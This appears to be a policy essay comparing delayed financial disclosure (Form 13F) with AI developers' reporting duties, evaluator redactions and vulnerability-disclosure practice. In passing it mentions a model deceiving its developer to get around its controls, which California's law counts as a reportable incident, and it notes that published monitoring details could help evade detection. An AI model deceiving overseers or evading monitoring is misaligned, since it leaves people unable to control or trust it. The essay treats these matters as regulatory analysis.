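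In this setting a long delay can do harm. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run was due to last about six weeks. If its competitors' reports had come out only after 45 days, Anthropic could have started training again before learning whether those competitors had used the time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar lag in its model of the race, in which firms can observe a rival's internal capabilities only some time after the rival has developed them.

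The effect may also depend on who receives the news. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could choose unsafe actions that paid more immediately and moved them forward faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind took more risks. A report that reassures the leader could therefore alarm everyone else. Real developers have even less reason to hold back than the participants, who risked only their own winnings, because much of the damage from an unsafe AI model could fall on people outside the company.

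## What must AI developers report today, and how soon?

AI developers must report some facts to governments in confidence and publish others when they release a model. No law in the European Union or the United States requires them to tell the public that a training run has begun, or sets a date by which they must publish what they have redacted. How long the public waits for a test result therefore depends mostly on when the company releases the model and what it lets outside evaluators publish.

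### Europe's two-week notice

The earliest deadline is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or it becomes known that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers can know this before training ends, because they have to plan large runs and reserve computers for them.

A company planning a run far above the threshold may therefore owe the notice before the run starts. Even without such planning, it would owe the notice soon after crossing the threshold. Suppose a run uses 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the 10²⁵ threshold on day 10, and the notice is due within two weeks, by day 24, with 76 days of training left.

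The public learns less than the Commission does, and later. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so a laboratory that trained a model purely for its own research might never have to notify the Commission.

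In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, but the Act's own deadlines still apply to it.

Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. Those acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days if they supply an interim report. The AI Office gets the full text, except for anything that national security law forbids the company to share. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company can remove commercially sensitive details from it.

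The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

### California: publication at release

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the European one, so a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require a notice to EU regulators but would not bring a company under the California law. Most of the law's demanding duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

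A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that large developers must also summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so using a model internally doesn't trigger publication.

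Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. If staff start using a model the day after a summary is sent, almost three months could pass before the state hears of it, or longer on a slower schedule.

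Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

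These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can share them within government, but the public will see only an anonymized annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027, the state should know by 17 January, but the public may have to wait until 1 January 2028.

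Developers can redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. They don't need the state's permission, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This preserves the evidence for an investigator, but the company doesn't have to publish it after the five years.

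The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company can leave out a worrying detail if it is a trade secret, but it can't give a false reassurance instead.

### New York and Illinois: faster incident reports

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

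Illinois follows on the same day with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking those of California and New York. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

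A company that operates in all three states will in effect have to work to the New York and Illinois deadlines. If it discovers a reportable incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027, and that discovery starts all three reporting periods, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 7 January and to California by 19 January.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers will have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

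The state won't necessarily see more than the public does. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written after the legislature passed the bill but before the governor signed it, explains that state authorities also receive the redacted version. Only the developer and its auditor would see any fact removed as a trade secret. The quality of the audits will therefore depend heavily on the auditors, whom the law requires to have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest.

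### Washington: access without a reporting law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the resulting weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reports would have gone only to the government, so there was no publication deadline.

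The current arrangement is about access to models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

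The public knows little about what companies tell the government under this framework. The administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a bill Anthropic circulated privately would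 have overridden some of those laws, but that the company has promised to rewrite that part.

### The deadlines together

| Event | Regulator deadline | Publication deadline | Permitted redactions | Does a redaction expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or will (EU AI Act) | 2 weeks | None for the notice; the Commission keeps a public list of models | Trade secrets and confidential business information | No date set |
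| Model goes on the market (EU code of practice) | By that day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No fixed date; summary only where necessary | Public summary: security and commercial details | No date set |
| Serious incident (EU code of practice) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None | Not applicable, since the report is confidential | Not applicable |
| New model released (California) | None separate from publication | By release | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | No; developer keeps the original for 5 years |
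| Assessment of risk from internal use (California) | Every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | None | Not applicable, since the report is confidential | Not applicable |
| Critical safety incident (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | State removes identifying details | No date set |
| Critical safety incident (New York, from 2027) | 72 hours | None for individual reports | Not applicable | Not applicable |
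| Critical safety incident (Illinois, from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None for individual reports | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Redacted copy to the state | 30 days, summary and redacted copy | Trade secrets and security, among others | No date set |
| Planned release (US voluntary framework) | Access up to 30 days before release | None | Not public | Not applicable |

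Suppose a large developer decides on 1 December 2026 to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and plans to sell it worldwide. Its notice to the Commission is due on 15 December. Training ends in March, and the company sends California its quarterly summary on 31 March. Staff begin using the model on 1 April. If the company takes part in the federal framework, the government might get access on 1 June. California's next summary is due on 30 June, and the company releases the model on 1 July.

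The public would get its first required report on 1 July, 198 days after the Commission's notice was due. California officials might not have heard about the model's internal use until 30 June. If the company delayed the release until October, the public would wait three more months, but the Commission's deadline would not change.

### Results that companies publish voluntarily

Companies also publish more than the law requires, and they set the delay for these disclosures themselves. Anthropic issues risk reports on its models, including some unreleased ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. He thinks a lag of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier, but "now it seems like quite a while".

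The same report included a score that competitors couldn't have measured themselves. An unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider every result from an internal model too sensitive to publish.

Outside reviews of the report took longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its first review on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report covers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its comments.

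Government testers also publish on their own schedules. AISI, the British institute, had an incident while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in July 2026 and published its investigation about three months later, in October. A careful investigation may well need that long. California's 15-day rule would have done little to inform the public even if it had applied, because reports under it are confidential.

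### What METR could not publish

On 5 November METR published a more ambitious assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a substitute for publication. It says the company can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see the unpublished evidence and give the public their conclusions.

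In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research and development. But the report opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

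METR had negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it could state its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Readers still cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

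The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the material would have helped competitors. The terms METR describes also include no date for restoring the redacted material, so evidence about October 2026 could stay secret long after competitors had found the same methods.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece, shows how much access can change an assessment. The evaluators had a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement 113 days after 15 July.

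On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was so commercially sensitive. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

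Byrne wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepts that there may be a case for keeping the material from the public, but argues that this doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that has to scrutinize the risks. White had cited competition in the letter as the reason for secrecy, but hadn't explained why a confidential copy would be unsafe. The obvious worry is a leak, and a committee of politicians may be more likely to leak a trade secret than a specialist regulator.

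### Who controls an evaluator's report

The terms of these arrangements were in dispute before METR published. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

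The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Another source, who knew about past dealings with the laboratories, told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap makes it hard to separate safety facts cleanly from trade secrets.

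*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

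Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with METR's October review. METR had worked with the company before, yet Anthropic had the right to veto that review. The company may have meant that it didn't use such powers in practice, and METR had agreed to the terms before the new access program. The negotiations were also moving quickly. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control, but one source thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

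At least one contract gives evaluators much more freedom. Stan reports that, according to the contract, the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. A company can therefore agree to give up the final say over publication, though the clause doesn't show how often an evaluator would be willing to use it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. No law requires companies to keep either promise, so outsiders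 have few ways to hold OpenAI to Altman's stronger one.

### Securities filings as another channel

Investors have started to receive information about AI research that no AI law requires. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Shareholders can sue if the form misstates a material fact or omits one that it should have included. If a company's value depends on how quickly its models improve, saying nothing about the use of AI in its research is risky.

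Anthropic's filing in October 2026 disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These figures became public within about a month of the quarter's end, sooner than many funds file Form 13F. They measure progress only roughly, since 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as many discoveries. But competitors can learn from them how far Anthropic has automated its engineering.

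On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews came out, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had thought it plausible that the July models already met that threshold. Investors and competitors could read the company's position immediately, but most of the evidence behind METR's assessment remained secret.

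Securities law is an unreliable substitute for an AI reporting rule, because the duty to disclose depends on a company's plans to raise money. A developer that stays private and sells no shares to the public doesn't have to file an S-1, however dangerous its models are. What counts as material also depends on what matters to investors. They would care about a test result that might delay a profitable product, but perhaps not about a result for an experimental model the company doesn't plan to sell.

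A company going public can submit drafts of its S-1 to the SEC's staff confidentially, as long as it makes the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. This delay lets the staff question the company for months before competitors see the filing.

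## Where does the comparison with finance hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with finance holds only for facts that resemble a share portfolio in the ways that make a delay useful. A training run's compute total is fairly similar to a holding reported on Form 13F. A finding that a model can break into computer networks is more like a software flaw, and security researchers have their own customs about when to publish such flaws.

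### When the need for secrecy ends

A fund loses its main ground for confidential treatment once it has made its last purchase. The closest equivalent in AI is the release of a model. Rivals then know the release date and can measure the model's abilities themselves, so they learn little from a report on either. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses whether the British and American testing institutes should share their pre-release results with other countries' institutes after a model is released. Developers might still resent this, but probably less than sharing before release.

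Training methods are different because they stay valuable after a model's release. A laboratory that finds a better way to teach a model to reason will use it in the next model and probably the one after. If it had to publish the method 45 days after release, competitors would get it while the laboratory was still relying on it.

Finance offers little precedent for publishing training methods, because Form 13F doesn't require a fund to disclose how it chooses investments. The form shows that a fund owns 2 million shares of an airline, but not the analysis behind the purchase. Readers can try to guess the reasoning, and some do it well. Requiring developers to publish their training methods, even after a long delay, would go further than Form 13F ever has.

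A developer also chooses its release date, and may never release a model it uses internally. A fund can't postpone its report this way, because the quarter ends whether or not the fund has finished buying.

### Front-running or copying

AI companies complain mostly about copying, but the studies of Form 13F support a delay mainly as a defense against front-running. The studies don't settle whether a fund loses anything to imitators once it has finished buying. The precedent is therefore strongest for plans to buy chips and for the start and end dates of training runs, which are probably not what the companies most want to hide.

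One reply is that the two harms overlap. In finance, imitators seem to do much of their damage by buying while the fund they copy is still buying. Similarly, a rival AI developer that adopts a new method before its inventor has released a model shortens the period in which the inventor can charge a high price. Delaying publication until some time after release would prevent this.

But the harm from disclosure is slower and less certain in AI. News of a fund's buying can raise the share price within minutes, but news of a training run has no immediate effect on prices, except perhaps those of chips and electricity. A rival still has to train its own model, which takes time and may not work. Imitators can also help a fund by pushing up the price of shares it already owns, whereas a laboratory whose methods spread usually just faces better competitors.

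### People who need the news sooner

If the public learns 45 days late that a pension fund owns shares in a brewery, almost nobody comes to harm. A hospital needs to know much more urgently if a new AI model could break into its computers.

Computer security has long faced this problem. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a program immediately after finding it, criminals can use it before the program's maker has written a fix. If the researcher never publishes it, the maker has little reason to hurry. The usual compromise, called coordinated disclosure, is to tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed time.

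CERT/CC, an American center that passes reports of flaws to software makers, sets that time at 45 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Form 13F uses the same number, but CERT/CC has its own reasons for choosing it. It thinks large organizations already find 45 days tough and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It normally publishes on schedule even if there is no patch, but may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. Before publishing, it tells trusted people who can help, including operators of critical infrastructure it believes are at risk.

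CERT/CC's 45-day delay in disclosing a software flaw protects the people who use the software. The researcher who reported the flaw gets credit for it, but the policy doesn't give anybody time to profit from the discovery. An AI developer therefore can't cite the policy to justify a 45-day delay meant to protect its lead.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and waits another 30 for users to install the patch if the maker finishes it in time. In July 2025 the team began a trial of publishing some information much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Even so, the alert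 gives attackers some idea of where to look, and the security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

The same split is possible for outside reviews of AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement under which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would learn less than they do from Project Zero's alerts, because they wouldn't know whether the reviewers had found anything wrong.

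### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a similar approach for a whole model in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

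For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had already written the text in April.

The public learned of the capability on the first day, 7 April, and was due to get the details as patches appeared. If a rule modeled on Form 13F had kept the capability secret for 45 days, software makers outside the program would not have learned of it until 22 May.

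Anthropic published its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) on the same date. By then the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write patches. Even private warnings can therefore arrive faster than recipients can act on them. In May, Anthropic published totals and a few examples, and promised more detail once users had installed the patches.

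Early publicity also had a downside, because it showed criminals and hostile governments that a model like this was worth stealing or copying. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. A figure like that is a useful warning but also good advertising, and Anthropic decided both what to announce and who would get a head start.

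Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modeled the value of such a head start. In their model, attackers must find a flaw and turn it into a working attack, while defenders must find it, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises its chance of success. With Mythos Preview, attackers have a 31 percent chance of finding a flaw in any week and then a 26 percent chance of building the attack. The two steps take them 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 weeks on average, or about seven. The same calculation for the other cases gives these averages for a single flaw, if attackers don't learn from the patch:

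| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defenders only; attackers have the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Users then take up to nine more weeks to install the patch. Releasing a new AI model to everyone at once puts defenders at a disadvantage because they have more steps to complete. In the main version of the formal model, the best policy is to give defenders the AI model 24 weeks early, which cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with simultaneous release. Withholding the AI model from both sides is worse than giving defenders a head start.

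The 24 weeks are only a rough guide. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and had to assume a cost of delay. When they model one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. Their model also has only one laboratory, so no competitor can release something similar in the meantime. And the head start gives defenders access to the AI model, which they can use to find and fix flaws, whereas a published test result only warns them.

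Delayed disclosure also suits software unusually well because its makers can fix the flaw, whereas nobody can make people immune to a new disease in 90 days. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a short warning might be useful immediately, but some details might never be safe to publish.

The SEC's rule on disclosing cyberattacks is a better precedent for urgent news than Form 13F, because it doesn't let a company delay disclosure just to protect itself from competitors.

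### When copying is welcome

Fund managers' research benefits the public, but an AI laboratory's research may or may not, depending on what it produces. People who think AI is advancing too fast may not mind if copying gives companies less incentive to make it more capable. But copying also helps companies that are behind catch up, so these people would still have reason to worry about it.

Safety methods are a clearer case, because the public usually gains if a competitor adopts them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on testing for dangerous capabilities is in the mutual interest of those involved, but that techniques for drawing more dangerous behavior out of a model could be sensitive to share.

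Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations by users or by the model itself. Describing how a company trains its model to be honest generally won't help anyone attack it, but describing the software that monitors the model might show an attacker how to avoid detection. A delay is a poor solution in both cases, because the public would benefit from learning about the training immediately, and the monitoring software may still be in use 45 days later.

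It can be hard to tell safety work from other research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes letting developers leave pure safety work out of their compute totals, but warns that there is no clean line and that companies may present other work as safety work. If safety methods had to be published sooner than other methods, companies would instead have an incentive to describe safety work as something else.

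Publication could also spread weak practices. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company might cite a competitor's weaker internal rules to argue that its own are good enough.

### Too few laboratories to hide in a total

Publishing only totals, as the SEC plans to do for short positions, hides individual firms' figures best when many firms contribute. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each could subtract its own figures from a total to estimate those of its rivals.

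Suppose a regulator publishes the combined compute of the largest training runs at four companies, and the total is 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that used 3 × 10²⁶ knows that the other three used 9 × 10²⁶ in total. If it can estimate two of those at 2 × 10²⁶ each, the last company must have used about 5 × 10²⁶. Outside estimates are often poor, so that figure may be wrong, but the company will have learned far more about its rivals than the regulator intended.

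Combined results can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses tests of more than 30 systems over two years to show how quickly abilities are improving, without trying to compare particular models or developers. That is enough for a government planning its defenses. Combining results works less well when they are recent, because a sudden jump in a month when only one company had a new model would point to that company.

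Sometimes it doesn't matter if readers can guess the developer's name. For example, a regulator could announce that at least one model can now complete a certain kind of cyberattack. Network defenders would get a warning, and competitors would learn little about how the developer achieved this.

### How to check the reports

Some fund managers still misreport their holdings, but the number of shares a fund owns is a definite fact. An examiner who doubts a fund's report can compare it with the records of the bank that holds the shares.

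A capability score depends partly on how hard the tester tried. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024, software that let models use tools and work in steps raised the average success rate on one programming test by almost 40 percent. The institute acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

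A company that wanted to avoid alarming its regulator could get a low score by testing its model less thoroughly, without falsifying anything, so a high score is much better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. A delayed score is easier to check once the model is on sale, because outsiders can repeat the test, but they can't do this for a model that stays inside the company.

An examiner can confirm that a fund owns 2 million shares without learning why it bought them, but an evaluator checking a capability score before publication has to see how the company ran the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing this information helps outsiders verify a company's safety claims but increases the risk of leaks.

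Compute totals are closer to financial accounts, as long as everyone counts the same things. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final training run and 4 × 10²⁵ on versions it abandons. Its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶, but it would fall under the threshold if it counted only the final run. Casper and colleagues criticize industry guidelines that would leave out abandoned versions.

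Casper and colleagues also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million on developing its V3 model. They say that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3. They recommend that developers produce itemized accounts that an auditor can check, as companies already do with their finances, and explain any estimates or exclusions.

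### What 45 days means in a fast race

A 45-day delay is a larger share of a laboratory's lead than of the time many investments are held. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, so the delay would cover more than a third of that gap.

A 45-day delay can be as long as the gap between the leading AI companies. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. If Anthropic had kept its result secret for 45 days, the public would have learned of the capability only after a second company had it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as having given defenders "a window of time", but Anthropic alone couldn't decide how long that window would last.

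A 45-day delay is less of a problem for following general progress. The institute once estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and has since found that the pace has increased. If the doubling time is now four months, the tasks become about 30 percent longer during a 45-day delay. After five months, which is how long a mutual fund can sometimes hide a purchase, they would be more than twice as long, and the published result would be badly out of date.

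Foreign competitors also weaken the comparison. Laboratories in any country can read a public report, even if their own governments require none. Foreign investors can read Form 13F too, but the worst they can do with it is cost a fund money. Many American officials and companies see the lead in AI as a matter of national security, and Anthropic argued in its April announcement that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead".

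This is a reason to be careful about what developers must publish, but a weak argument for any particular delay. Foreign laboratories can already study released models and train their own on the models' answers. If a fact would seriously help a hostile government, it may well still help after 45 days, and a confidential report to the regulator would be safer than delayed publication.

### Other proposals to borrow from securities law

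*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different use of securities law for AI, modeled on the SEC's cyberattack rule. Listed companies would report serious AI incidents on Form 8-K within the usual four business days, and describe in each annual report how they use AI and manage its risks. The paper argues that disclosing important information matters more than disclosing often.

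One study found that companies mostly use Form 8-K to share good news about AI. It collected 7,856 AI-related filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and used an AI model to classify the tone of those with enough text. About two thirds were positive, and few concerned safety.

The proposal has practical advantages. Courts and investors already understand the legal test for what is material. Strauss and colleagues also believe the cyberattack rule has worked, and that companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form.

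But under the proposal, a company would report an incident only if it meaningfully affected the business, for example if an AI system mispriced loans or a failure interrupted service. The company might not have to report that an internal model had become able to design a weapon. The proposal also doesn't deal with competitors, because its purpose is to inform investors quickly.

Large AI developers could also stay outside the system by remaining private. Strauss and colleagues blame the 2012 JOBS Act. Before it, a private company had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders. The threshold is now 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or high-income investors. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder, and employees paid in shares don't count. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such vehicles and limit how much a company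 can raise privately before it has to report, perhaps to $1 billion.

### Which facts fit the comparison

The comparison with finance holds best for compute totals. These mainly reveal a company's timing and spending, which matter less to rivals once the model is out. An auditor could check the totals if regulators settled what to count, and delaying their publication would put few people in danger. This applies only if the total is published without the model's size or a description of its training data.

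The comparison with finance is weakest for training methods. These can remain valuable for several generations of models, so a fixed publication date would often come too early for the developer. Form 13F provides no precedent for requiring developers to publish them, though regulators may need to see some in confidence. Safety methods are an exception. Developers should generally publish them without delay, leaving out details that would help someone get around a safeguard.

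The comparison with finance holds for ordinary test scores, such as those for mathematics or programming, until the model is released. A developer has a reasonable case for keeping them private while it finishes the model, much as a fund has for keeping its trades private while it finishes buying. After release, competitors can run the tests themselves, so a further delay mostly keeps the results from people who can't afford to run them. If the company never releases the model, the scores need a publication date that doesn't depend on release.

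For dangerous-capability results, software-flaw disclosure is a better guide than Form 13F. The government and the people who can defend against the danger should hear first, and the public should usually get a short warning soon afterward. The details can wait until defenses are ready, which may take weeks for a browser flaw and much longer for a biological threat. Staying ahead of competitors is a poor reason for a developer to delay the warning.

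## How could a delayed-publication rule for AI be designed, and what are the alternatives?

No AI law in Europe or the United States sets a date by which a developer must publish what it has reported in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes which facts developers might report and to whom, but leaves the timing open. Kolt and colleagues ask whether a deadline should depend on the calendar or on what a model can do, and whether governments should get reports on a different schedule from everyone else.

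One possible design, described below, sets separate deadlines for disclosure to the regulator and to the public, as the SEC's 2026 proposal for Form N-PORT does. All its time periods are assumptions.

### What triggers a report

The simplest trigger would be a model's release, but companies use their models before releasing them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A company would also be tempted to rush a report due by release day, because a late report would delay the product.

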